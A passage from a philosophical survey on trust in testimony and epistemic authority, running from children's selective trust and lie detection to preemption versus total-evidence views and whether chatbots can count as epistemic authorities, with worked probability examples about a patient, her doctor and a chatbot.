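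Children get better at judging whom to trust as they grow older. Fabrice Clément, Koenig and Paul Harris found that four- and five-year-olds tended to prefer a puppet with a good record, but also to trust what they had seen themselves when the puppet contradicted it. Three-year-olds were less selective. In a study by Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber, the experimenters announced that a puppet was a "big liar". Three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway, while children aged four and over inferred that the opposite of what it said was true.

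So young children are not simply gullible. This helps the reductionists a little but does not solve their problem, because the youngest learners are the least selective and have already learned a great deal. Children also choose informants for reasons other than accuracy. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* lists studies in which they favoured the older, stronger, more familiar or nicer informant, and *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* adds attractiveness and group membership.

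### Whether people are on guard

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued, partly from the experiments with children, that humans have evolved mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Speakers often gain by misleading their hearers. If hearers had no defence, they would eventually do better not to listen, and communication would collapse. It has not collapsed, so hearers must have some way of adjusting their trust. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. People walk through a crowd without fear of collision, but they pay a little attention to where everyone is going, usually without noticing that they do.

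Older experiments by Daniel Gilbert seemed to show that people accept everything first and reject some of it later. Participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Uri Hasson and others repeated the experiment with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

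The strongest evidence against vigilance comes from research on lie detection. Michaelian reports in *The evolution of testimony* that people who watch strangers on video tell lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. This is partly because they look for the wrong signs. In a survey of 75 countries, 64 per cent of people said that liars look away. But of 46 studies that measured this, 5 found that liars avert their gaze more than truth-tellers, 6 found the reverse and 35 found no difference.

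This threatens Fricker's advice as well. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) had already argued that a hearer who monitors speakers does no better than one who trusts blindly. Suppose that 90 of 100 statements are honest and true and 10 are lies, and that a hearer judges both kinds correctly 54 per cent of the time. She accepts about 49 of the true statements and 5 of the lies, so about 91 per cent of what she believes is true. Someone who believed all 100 would be right 90 per cent of the time, and would also believe the 41 true statements she rejected. Real hearers reject far fewer because they lean towards belief, but that hardly counts in favour of their monitoring.

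Michaelian concludes that testimony is reliable mostly because speakers are honest. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied that their honesty is itself largely an effect of hearers' vigilance. The two explanations are difficult to separate, just as a train full of passengers with tickets might show that people are honest or that they fear the inspector. If hearers detect lies little better than chance, the fear of being caught on the spot would probably not deter many people. But liars also have to worry about being found out later, and the 54 per cent figure measures only what hearers notice at the time.

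Michaelian also points out that the children in the puppet experiments already knew, or could easily see, which informant was unreliable. The results show that children can use such information, not that they can detect an unreliable source without it. Shieber (2023), in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, goes further and suggests that people attend more to a speaker's status than to whether the speaker is telling the truth, which would fit the children's preference for strong and attractive informants.

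The critics seem right about demeanour, and a patient who studies her doctor's face for signs of deceit is probably wasting her time. Their evidence is less relevant to competence, which Michaelian largely sets aside, and in a clinic an honest mistake is more likely than deceit. For judging competence, a source's *track record*, meaning how often it has been right on questions whose answers have since become known, is much more useful than its manner. Even four-year-olds can use track records to some extent.

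### A source with no track record

Suppose the patient's chatbot came out last week and is untested. Hume would ask what experience she has of similar sources, and she would have to decide whether it resembles a doctor, a search engine or last year's chatbot. Fricker would tell her not to believe it until she had some reason to think it reliable about legs. Reid's permission to trust rests on a human disposition to speak the truth, so it does not obviously cover a program. Burge's principle, as worded, does not specify who is speaking and might cover one, but anyone who has heard that chatbots make things up already has a reason for doubt. A reliabilist would say that her belief is justified if the chatbot is in fact reliable, though she cannot tell whether it is. Lackey would require both that the chatbot be reliable and that the patient have some modest reason of her own to believe it.

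When children don't know how accurate people are, they judge them by how much information they offer. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, children preferred to learn from people who had made informative but unconfirmed claims over people who had only uttered tautologies and so had never been wrong. This may be a sensible way for children to judge other people, but it is a poor way to judge a chatbot, which will give a full and specific answer whether or not it has the facts.

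The choice between the views matters most at the beginning. As a rough model, let a cautious user start as if she had already seen the chatbot give one right answer and one wrong one, and a trusting user as if she had seen nine right and one wrong. Each estimates its reliability by adding the real answers to the imaginary ones. Before any test the cautious user puts it at 50 per cent and the trusting user at 90. If it then gets 6 of 10 questions right, their estimates are

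(1 + 6) / (2 + 10) ≈ 58 per cent and (9 + 6) / (10 + 10) = 75 per cent.

After the chatbot has answered 100 questions and got 60 right, the two users' estimates of its reliability are 60 and 63 per cent, so their starting philosophies hardly matter. But to reach these estimates, both users have to find out which answers were right. The patient can test the chatbot on questions she already knows the answers to, though these will mostly be easier than her question about her leg.

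## Whether an authority's word should replace one's own reasons

Suppose the patient has decided that her doctor deserves her trust. Before the appointment, she was fairly sure that she had a clot, because her aunt once had one and her own leg looked much the same. The doctor says it is an infection. On the preemption view, his verdict should replace her own reasons, while on the total evidence view, she should weigh it along with everything else she knows, including what happened to her aunt.

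### From political authority to belief

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended preemption in a 2012 book. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* quotes her view that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason "replaces my other reasons" rather than simply being added to them. The reason also does not depend on what the authority believes. If the doctor had said "clot", the patient would have had just as good a reason to believe in a clot.

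When an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons for a belief, those reasons can still support other beliefs, as Zagzebski (2017) explains in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*. The patient can mention her aunt on a family history form, but she should not use her aunt's case to decide whether the doctor is right about the leg.

Zagzebski took the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who had developed it for political authority. In a simple case, two neighbours ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute about a fence. If each then weighs the ruling against his own arguments, the dispute is still unsettled. The ruling is useful only if it replaces the arguments that the arbitrator has already weighed. Raz thought that an authority is normally legitimate if people do what they have reason to do more reliably by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Zagzebski's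 test for belief is similar. The patient may treat the doctor as an authority if she judges, as carefully as she can, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing him than by working it out herself.

In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren accepts preemption but thinks that Zagzebski follows Raz too closely. A law telling everyone to drive on the left creates a reason to do so, even if there was none before, whereas a doctor can only pass on the good reasons he already has for believing that a patient has an infection.

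Keren concludes that being more reliable than the patient is not enough to make someone an authority. In his example, Al, a confused man, knows that Sue, a student, is very likely to get some question wrong, but slightly less likely than he is. Copying her answer is the best Al can do, but he is not justified in believing it. He would need a good reason to think that she has good reasons for her answer, which is what Hardwig asked of the patient. Zagzebski saw the problem and said that her test needed qualifications, but according to Keren she did not supply them.

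### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption is that it makes people right more often. Raz imagined a man who is deciding whether to sell some shares and knows only that his financial adviser makes the right decision more often than he does. Zagzebski thought the same reasoning worked for belief.

Suppose the doctor and the patient both answer 100 yes-or-no questions about her health. He gets 90 right and she gets 60 right. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong when he is.

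| | Patient is right | Patient is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor is right | 54 | 36 | 90 |
| Doctor is wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They disagree on 42 questions, and she is right on only 6 of those. If she always follows him, she gets 90 right. If she overrides him on a random half of their disagreements, she loses 18 right answers and gains 3, so she gets 75. Her best policy is to follow him every time, as it is with any adviser whose mistakes she cannot spot.

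She is right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only one time in seven when she overrides him. This is because she can override him only on questions where he, a much better judge, has reached the opposite answer.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people do worse than rats. A green light flashes 75 per cent of the time and a red one otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. The rats choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to predict green about 75 per cent of the time. If their guesses are unrelated to the order of the flashes, they are right only about 62 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Zagzebski concludes that once we have identified an expert, we should follow the expert's advice every time.

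Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that this would be a reason to follow the expert, not to replace one's own reasons with the expert's word. People could do as well as the rats if they kept all their reasons but always let the expert's word outweigh them. She adds that they could do even better by making an exception whenever they were certain, or knew, that the expert was wrong.

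Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, objects to this exception because laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and their certainty may come from their ignorance of the subject. By the table's figures, the exception would raise the patient's score only if, in cases where she disagrees with the doctor, she felt certain more than six times as often when she was right as when she was wrong. An exception for what she *knows* would be safe, but she would have to tell what she knows from what she merely feels sure of.

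### Why a layperson's reasons might stop counting

The track-record argument shows that patients do better by following the doctor, but not why their own reasons should lose their force. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, try to explain this with a more general idea about evidence. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of Fred, who sees some widgets that look red and then hears from a trustworthy colleague that they are under a red light. Fred has learned nothing about their real colour, but he can no longer use his impression to judge it. Philosophers call the colleague's remark an *undercutting defeater*, a reason to think that a piece of evidence does not support what it seemed to support.

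Constantin and Grundmann think that the doctor's verdict does the same to the patient's reasons. She took the swelling as a sign of a clot, but the doctor, who knows more about swellings, has also seen it and concluded that it is an infection. She therefore has good reason to think that he has already evaluated her evidence, and done so better than she did.

This also answers Lackey's suggestion that the authority's word could simply outweigh everything else. That could work if the only question were whether to believe in an infection, but people also believe things more or less firmly. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, describes an authority who is 78 per cent confident of something. A layperson who gives any weight to her own contrary reasons will end up below 78 per cent. If 78 per cent is the best available estimate, she has made hers worse, and she can match it only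 by giving her own reasons no weight.

Constantin and Grundmann claim that an authority's verdict replaces a layperson's own evidence, but Hexsel describes two limits they place on this claim. The verdict replaces only evidence within the authority's field, and it doesn't replace evidence that the layperson has reason to believe the authority ignored.

Keren's defence starts from how people criticise one another. Suppose Trevor says "Trust me" and his hearer believes him without looking at the other evidence. Trevor cannot complain that she should have looked at it, because he asked her to trust him. Esther, who gives the hearer very good evidence instead of asking for trust, could make that complaint. Keren concludes that to trust someone is to see yourself as having a reason not to take precautions. Parents who trust a babysitter do not put cameras all over the house. Likewise, a patient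 who trusts her doctor's word has a reason not to go through the evidence again as a precaution. If the doctor is an authority, Keren thinks it would even be irresponsible for the patient to form her belief by weighing the evidence herself.

Dormandy (2017), in an article also called *Epistemic Authority*, doubts that our criticisms of others support replacing one's own reasons with an authority's word. We criticise people who reject what scientists tell them for clinging to a belief after learning that an authority disagrees, without asking what they did with their other reasons. Keren's account of trust seems accurate, but a parent may trust a babysitter and still be better off with cameras. Constantin and Grundmann's argument is better because it explains why the patient's reasons stop counting, and therefore when they should still count.

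### The same numbers by Bayes' rule

*Bayes' rule* updates the odds of a claim by multiplying them by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely at first. The doctor is right 90 per cent of the time, so his word alone makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of whatever he says. The patient's own judgement alone gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1.

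If they agree, the odds that they are right are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, or about 93 per cent. If they disagree, the odds are 9 / 1.5 = 6 to 1 in the doctor's favour, or about 86 per cent. Someone who weighs all the evidence will therefore side with the doctor every time, so she too will get 90 questions right. On yes-or-no verdicts, the two views usually lead to the same answer.

They differ in how confident the patient should be. If she preempts, she is 90 per cent confident of every answer. That is correct on average, since 93 per cent on the 58 agreements and 86 per cent on the 42 disagreements average to 90. But she ignores some information about which of the doctor's answers are more likely to be wrong.

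This matters if the patient is allowed to suspend judgement, an option Keren thinks Zagzebski overlooked when borrowing Raz's argument. A man who cannot decide whether to sell his shares has in effect decided to keep them, but a patient who cannot decide what is wrong with her leg can go on having no opinion. If she suspends judgement on all 42 disagreements, she has 58 beliefs, of which 4 are false. If she always follows the authority, she has 100 beliefs, of which 10 are false. Suspending judgement therefore leaves her with 6 fewer false beliefs and 36 fewer true ones.

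Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to be wrong. Suppose we give her one point for a true belief and take away eight for a false one. If she always follows the doctor, she scores 90 − 80 = 10. If she suspends judgement whenever they disagree, she scores 54 − 32 = 22. If a false belief loses her only one point, she scores 80 by always following and 50 by suspending judgement. In medicine, suspending judgement often means having a scan, which makes it more attractive than it would be in a quiz.

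Suspending judgement is also more attractive when the authority is only slightly better than the layperson. Dormandy mentions an authority who is right 70 per cent of the time and a layperson who is right 60 per cent. If their errors are independent, the authority is right in only about 61 per cent of their disagreements, so a cautious person might well prefer to have no opinion.

These calculations assume that the patient's errors are independent of the doctor's. If she formed her opinion from the same swelling he examined, and he learned everything from it that she did and more, the odds stay at 9 to 1 whether or not she agrees with him. In that case, a person who applies the total evidence view correctly will do just what Constantin and Grundmann recommend.

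The views lead to different verdicts when the patient has evidence about her own case that the doctor lacked, and that evidence is stronger than 9 to 1. Suppose he tells her that a penicillin tablet is safe for her, and he is right about such things nine times in ten. But she once had a severe reaction to penicillin, which nobody told him about. Suppose also that a history like hers is 30 times as common among people the tablet would harm as among people it would not. The odds that it is safe for her are then 9 to 30, or about 23 per cent. A strict preemptionist would still have to believe that the tablet was safe, whereas anyone else would hold off taking it and call the doctor.

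Hardly any preemptionist is that strict. Constantin and Grundmann would let the patient use her allergy because she has reason to think that the doctor did not consider it. Zagzebski could say that the doctor was not an authority on this question for this patient. Weaker evidence can matter too. If a history like hers were only three times as common among people the tablet would harm as among those it would not, the odds would still be 3 to 1 that it was safe for her, but few people would accept a 25 per cent chance of harm.

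### The expert as adviser

Lackey thinks we should always treat experts as advisers. At a trial, each side may call its own expert, and the jurors weigh what the experts say along with the rest of the evidence. If an expert's word settled the matter, the jurors would have little left to do. Lackey also compares experts to personal trainers, who sometimes almost do the exercises for a client and sometimes sit back and watch.

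A good adviser has to be able to explain their advice. In Lackey's example, an oncologist tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer. She is right, but she is relying only on a colleague's word and has not seen the test results, so she could not answer his questions. Lackey thinks she should not have flatly announced the diagnosis, even though she may have known it. If experts were only authorities, saying that an expert had told her would be enough.

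Preemptionists may object that many laypeople cannot use an adviser's explanations. Someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue may have nothing to weigh the answer against. Lackey replies that the layperson can still have evidence about the scientist's reliability, and that the scientist's word may count for so much that the layperson is almost bound to accept it. This reply is fair, but it leaves little practical difference between an adviser and an authority for people who know nothing about the subject.

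### Absurd claims and corrupt authorities

Lackey's adviser model easily explains why a patient can reject an absurd claim. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells his patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski says the patient can stop regarding him as an authority, because the patient trusts her own belief that this is too many pills more than she trusts his competence. Lackey asks how the advice could strike the patient as absurd if she had set aside everything she knew about pills. Comparing the advice with what she already knows sounds like weighing the evidence.

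Grundmann answers that the patient has set aside only her medical reasons. Some absurd claims conflict with things anyone can know, and it takes no medical training to work out that 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second. He also warns that a true claim can seem absurd. If 12 metres were added to a rope that fits tightly around the equator, it would stand about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round (12 / 2π ≈ 1.9), but most people think it would still lie almost flat. A layperson who rejected whatever struck her as obviously false would reject this too. Grundmann's distinction works well for the pills, but an expert can also make an error that only medical knowledge would reveal. He accepts that the layperson has to go along with an error of that kind.

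Lackey also worries about people who learned whom to trust from the wrong people. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may reflect as carefully as she can and still conclude that her elders are her best guide to the truth, because the beliefs she relies on when reflecting also came from them. By Zagzebski's test, she may then let their word replace her own reasons. The more isolated the community, the more easily its beliefs will pass the test.

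Zagzebski replies that communities, like individuals, have to take seriously how others see them, since outsiders are usually the ones who notice a community's prejudices. If a belief is rational, rational people elsewhere should in principle be able to recognise that. This may help someone who meets outsiders and has not learned to dismiss them.

The total evidence view does not do much better at first, because nearly all of this woman's evidence also came from her elders. But if she later meets people who contradict what she grew up believing, she can count this directly against the belief. On the preemption view, the disagreement matters only if it gives her a reason to doubt her elders. If she does lose faith in them, Lackey points out, she may have very little other evidence to fall back on, because she never saw any need to collect it.

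An authority can be competent and still dishonest. Hexsel discusses another of Lackey's examples, an American gynaecologist who used his medical position to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. Suppose such a doctor tells a patient that what he is doing is standard practice. Hexsel argues that preemption does not cover this claim, even though it is within his field, because preemption applies to what an authority believes and this doctor does not believe what he is saying. If his behaviour has already given her reason to doubt his honesty, she need not take his word for anything. That seems right, but it means that a patient must judge her doctor's sincerity before preemption begins and be ready to judge it again at any point.

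### Understanding and one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Jäger thinks that preemption leaves out much of what authorities are for. He calls it a "Hobbesian approach" and prefers a "Socratic account", on which a good authority also helps us to see where our own considerations belong among the reasons for and against a claim. He finds preemption especially problematic when we already agree with the authority. Suppose a student proves a theorem correctly and her professor then tells her that it is true. If she preempts, she has to give up the proof as her reason for believing the theorem and believe it because the professor does. *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) similarly objects that preemption is a kind of closed-mindedness towards ourselves.

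According to Popowicz, Zagzebski accepts that deferring has a drawback, but thinks we should prefer true beliefs when we cannot have both more of them and beliefs that reflect all our reasons. A preemptionist can also say that someone who defers on whether something is true can still find out why. The patient can believe the doctor and still ask him how he ruled out a clot. This reply is less convincing in a classroom than in a clinic, because the purpose of a classroom is understanding.

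Dormandy objects to preemptionists' view of what a belief should be based on. In her example, a botanist leading a hike tells you that some purple flowers are Bavarian gentians. If you already had some reason to think so from reading about gentians, a preemptionist would have you stop relying on it. Dormandy thinks that your belief should rest on both the botanist's word and your reading, since you can then be more confident of it. It will also be more stable, just as a poll of 100,000 people gives a more stable estimate than a poll of 100 with the same result.

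Keren argued in an earlier paper that this counts the same reason twice, since the botanist has probably taken into account whatever you read. Dormandy answers that if the botanist turns out to be a fraud, what you read will still support your belief. That is a good reason to keep what you read as a backup, but it does not show that it should make you more confident while you have no reason to doubt her.

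Dormandy agrees that your own reasons should not change your mind when they count against what the authority says. But she thinks they lose all their force once you learn the authority's view, so excluding them is unnecessary, "like muzzling a toothless dog". She also points out that Raz excluded only reasons against doing what an authority commands, so a person who obeys the law against killing may also refrain from killing because it is wrong.

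The arithmetic does not support treating the two kinds of reason so differently. If the doctor's word alone makes the patient 90 per cent confident, and her own agreement would raise this to 93, then her disagreement must lower it, because her confidence across the two cases has to average out at 90. If the doctor has already made full use of her reasons, neither should change her confidence. So the patient mainly needs to know whether the doctor has already considered what she knows, and Constantin and Grundmann's two limits help her more with that than Dormandy's distinction does.

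### Lange's rule for AI systems

Lange thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI systems than for people. He grants that preemption looks particularly attractive for AI. Some AI systems are very accurate within a narrow field, and they do not get tired or have careers to protect, though the companies that build them have many interests.

Any authority may have missed something that a layperson knows. Lange thinks people are more likely to assume that an AI system has already taken everything into account, because it is so often right and they cannot see how it works. He also worries that people may become stuck with a bad authority. A human expert may hesitate or contradict himself, which gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong. AI systems often show no such signs, and some also influence what their users see and read, so a user may never come across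 the evidence against them. Finally, a doctor who gives up her own reasons and relies on a program's bare output may get no reasons in return, and so end up depending on the program without understanding the case.

Like the point about opacity, these objections apply best to systems that produce only a label or a score. A chatbot can express doubt and revise its answer when a user gives it new information. These abilities weaken Lange's objections somewhat, but only if the chatbot expresses doubt when it is more likely to be wrong.

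Lange proposes that a user should withhold or reconsider deference to an AI authority under any of four conditions:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the field in which someone has tested the system.
- **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **A conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

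Otherwise the user should defer. Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but it is close to Constantin and Grundmann's version of preemption. Both make deference the default for a recognised authority and suspend it when the authority has missed something or strayed outside its field. Lange claims that the rule should help professionals keep their skills, because they have to stay alert to these conditions. It also gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values, since somebody has to notice when one of the conditions holds.

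A hospital might be able to apply the rule, but it is harder for the patient at home with her chatbot. A program that detects fractures in X-rays has a fairly clear field, and its makers can say what they tested it on. A general chatbot will answer questions about almost anything, and the patient can't easily find out whether anyone has tested it on worried people's descriptions of swollen calves.

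Signs of unreliability are also hard for one person to detect. Suppose she checks ten of the chatbot's answers. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, she has about a 26 per cent chance of finding two or more errors. If it is right only 80 per cent of the time, the chance is about 62 per cent. Finding two errors should make her more suspicious, but she would not know which kind of chatbot she had, so she would still need published tests.

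The patient can easily notice a conflict by comparing the chatbot's answer with her doctor's. But Lange's condition requires a *comparably reliable* authority, so to apply it she has to know how reliable each of them is. If both are right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, then when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If one is much less reliable, she still has good reason to side with the other.

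She is best placed to apply the condition about novel evidence. She cannot be sure what the doctor noticed when he examined her, but she can reread what she typed to the chatbot. If she never mentioned her long flight, the chatbot probably did not take it into account. Lange suggests that a user can put such a reason to the system and ask for a new assessment, which here takes a few seconds. But she may not realise that the flight matters. Unlike Bayes' rule, the condition also does not distinguish between a weak new reason and a strong one. If the odds are 9 to 1 that the chatbot's answer is right, and her new reason counts 2 to 1 against it, the answer is still more than four times as likely to be right as wrong.

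All this assumes that the chatbot is an authority. Lange concedes that few current AI systems easily qualify, since they would need sustained accuracy in their field, regular reliability checks and some way for users to notice when one of the conditions holds. He thinks some medical imaging programs come close. If a source falls short, it makes little sense to ask whether its word should replace the patient's reasons, but its word may still be useful evidence. Suppose that infection and a clot are the only possibilities and are equally likely at first. The doctor, who is right 90 per cent of the time, says "infection", while the chatbot, which is right 70 per cent of the time, says "clot". If their errors are independent, the odds of an infection are 27 to 7, a probability of about 79 per cent. The patient should still believe the doctor, but a 21 per cent chance of a clot is a good reason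 to ask him for a scan.

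## Whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority

Lange doubts that many current AI systems are reliable enough to be authorities, a question that testing could settle. Other philosophers think that no amount of reliability would make a program an authority, because it has no beliefs, understands nothing and cannot answer for its mistakes. Each objection concerns something that the patient's doctor has and her chatbot may lack. She needs to know how much that matters, even if she doesn't care whether philosophers call the chatbot an authority.

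### Beliefs or usefulness

Lange describes belief-based accounts, on which an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgements. He cites Alvin Goldman, who defined an expert as someone with more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people, and a very substantial number of true ones. A program with no beliefs fails this test however often it is right. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) thinks it reasonable to assume that current AI systems have no genuine mental states, though he notes that some philosophers disagree.

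Functional accounts define epistemic authority by what a source can do for someone. On Jäger's definition, a source is an authority for a person, in some field and at some time, if two conditions hold. First, she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach her epistemic goals in that field, such as true belief, knowledge or understanding. Second, it is able to help because it is in a substantially better position than she is.

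The person must correctly believe that the source has an advantage over her, so an excellent program that she distrusts is not an authority for her, and neither is a poor one that she admires. The advantage must also be substantial. Jäger would not normally call someone who is right 80 per cent of the time an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. A source can be an authority for one goal without being one for another. A program that labels X-rays without comment might be an authority for a nurse who wants to know whether a bone is broken, but not for a student who wants to understand how to tell.

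Jäger was writing mainly about people. He accepts that we also speak of instruments and theories as having authority, but he thinks the authority of persons is arguably more fundamental, since people produce the instruments and theories. His definition requires an authority to be "prepared" to help. A sufficiently good program could meet that definition if "prepared" only means ready for use, but not if it means willing.

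Rico Hauswald would change the definition of authority so that language models, the programs behind chatbots, could count as authorities. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out the problem Hauswald started from. People use language models much as novices use human authorities, but on the standard view an authority knows or understands more than a novice does, and language models seem to do neither. So we must deny that they are authorities, grant that they have something like beliefs, or revise the standard view. On Hauswald's revised view, deferring to a language model means taking its outputs as signs that something is true, strong enough to justify believing it. The outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably related to the truth.

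Bell objects that this is too broad. A tree's rings are a reliable sign of its age, so they would count as an authority on it. Jäger's definition excludes the tree because it is not prepared to help anyone, but the definition may still include a pocket calculator. That seems harmless, since a calculator is better than most of us at long division.

Bell also suspects that there is no fact about what an epistemic authority is, because philosophers made up the category for their own purposes. He is right that a new definition will not tell anyone which of two AI systems to believe, but the old definitions still raise the question of whether a source without beliefs or understanding is a worse source.

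### Accuracy without understanding

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that high predictive accuracy does not make an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities and character of the person who has it. On their account, expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, and intellectual abilities that these systems do not display. They therefore deny that a system's high accuracy obliges people to rely on its predictions. According to a summary of the article, the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, they think AI systems can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

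Accuracy figures describe cases that somebody has already tested, so understanding can matter even when the answers have been right. A doctor who understands how clots form can work out what to expect in a patient unlike any he has seen, but a program that has only learned which symptoms usually go together may not be able to. If a program also did well on unfamiliar cases, that would remove much of the practical worry, but it would not settle whether the program understood anything.

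*Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) gives a more social reason for denying that AI systems are experts. Becoming an expert takes both individual accomplishment and recognition by others, so a program does not become one just by solving problems somewhat as people do.

Functionalists can accept all this and reply that a source can be an authority without being an expert, as a parent is when explaining thunder to a four-year-old. Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply similarly to another critic in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*. They say that people who compare AI with human experts claim only that AI could be a source of authority and trust. They add that something may be both an instrument and an expert.

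A source may not need to believe what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lackey's example of Stella, a creationist teacher who teaches her class what the textbooks say about evolution but does not believe it. The children seem to learn that humans evolved from an earlier species, although their teacher doesn't know it. But Stella is passing on what the textbooks' authors believed. A chatbot often combines material from many texts into a statement that nobody has made before, so there may be nobody who believed it. In that case, the statement's accuracy has to be established separately.

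Lange replies more boldly. He finds it very plausible that some AI systems already serve as authorities, and he counts this as a reason to reject belief-based accounts. This will not persuade Ferrario and his colleagues, who deny that these systems are authorities.

As an alternative, they argue that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent, which can be both an expert and an authority. This account fits a radiologist who knows when to overrule her software. It helps the patient at home less, because she would be part of the hybrid, and as Jäger notes, nobody is an authority over herself at a given moment.

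### Vouching for what one says

When the doctor tells the patient that her leg is infected, he gives her evidence about her leg. On the *assurance view* of testimony, he also vouches for what he says and takes responsibility for it, and this assurance helps justify her belief. Jäger suggests that a speaker could make the assurance explicit by adding "Take my word for it!" If someone later challenges the patient's belief, she can refer them to the doctor.

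Defenders of this view hold that an assurance is not evidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there, whether or not they meant to leave it, but a speaker cannot assure anyone of anything by accident. In Edward Hinchman's version, the speaker must intend to give the hearer a reason for belief, and the hearer must get that reason by recognising the intention. A chatbot without intentions cannot give this kind of assurance.

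Mizrahi concludes that language models are not authorities, because they cannot take responsibility for their outputs. The same difficulty arises in science, where researchers often depend on colleagues whose work they cannot follow, as the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example do. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, reports wide agreement that such dependence requires trust and not just reliance, and that only agents who can be held accountable can be trusted in this way. If so, scientists who depend on an AI system need some other justification for doing so.

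Lackey's best-known objection to the assurance view involves an eavesdropper. A friend tells you the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Your friend gave the assurance only to you, yet your belief seems no better justified than hers. Likewise, if the patient's sister were listening behind the curtain, she would have as good a reason as the patient to think the leg was infected.

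The objection suggests that an assurance affects what the speaker owes the hearer more than how likely the statement is to be true. If the doctor was careless, the patient has grounds for complaint that her sister, who only overheard him, does not. Accountability can still be evidence that the statement is true, because a doctor who could lose his licence has a reason to be careful, but the sister can use that evidence too. A chatbot has no licence to lose, although its maker may lose customers or a lawsuit. A patient who relies on a chatbot therefore has one less reason to expect care, though good test results could make up for that, and she may have nobody to hold responsible.

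Small children are also a problem for the assurance view. Most children cannot recognise intentions about other people's mental states until they are five or six, but they learn from their parents well before that. This objection is about what the hearer must recognise, so it does not show that a speaker needs no intentions.

### Testimony or an instrument reading

A chatbot's answer counts as testimony on the broad definition. But according to Bell, most philosophers require an intention to communicate, and on their definitions the answer would not be testimony. It might then be more like a thermometer reading.

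A thermometer's reading is a sign of temperature because the instrument responds to heat in a regular way. Its user needs to know whether it is accurate, over what range, and whether it is damaged, but not whether it is sincere. Freiman (2023) argues that this instrument model does not fit conversational AI, because it concerns signs and indicators, while a chatbot produces sentences with content of their own. The testimony model covers sentences but assumes a human speaker. He proposes a third category, technology-based beliefs.

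Freiman later coined the term "AI-testimony" for an output that states or implies something, is produced without direct human involvement, and strikes its audience much as human testimony does. Bell tests this definition with the case of a student who has several language models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one of the essays and hands it in as her own. Her professor realizes she didn't write it but learns something about Soviet media from it. The essay may not count as AI-testimony, because the student's choice may amount to direct human involvement, even though the professor clearly seems to have learned from an AI system.

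Bell prefers to set the definitions aside and treat an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier, unless it differs from one in a way that matters to the question at hand. A track record means the same thing for a chatbot as for a doctor, so we can apply what we already know about using track records. We can't do the same with sincerity, and chatbots bring some risks of their own, such as hacking. This is sensible advice, but it depends on how well the user can judge which differences matter. Magnus is less hopeful. In *On trusting chatbots*, he surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a novel challenge.

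Whether the AI's answer is testimony or an instrument reading changes what the patient should do. If it is testimony, a non-reductionist might let her believe it by default, and she can treat the reasons that come with it as she would a doctor's. If it is an instrument reading, she needs evidence that the instrument works on cases like hers before she believes it. A reason such as "the warmth suggests infection" is then more output that needs the same evidence.

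The intermediate view seems closest to the truth. The patient should want test results for the chatbot, as she would for an instrument, but she can also read its answer and check parts of it, such as a claim that long flights make clots more likely. The conclusion is harder to check. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-enabled washing machine that predicts when it will finish. Its owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction, because she is there when the machine stops. The patient may never find out whether the chatbot was right, and even if she does, the chatbot may be less reliable on her next question.

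### Reliability without a route to the answer

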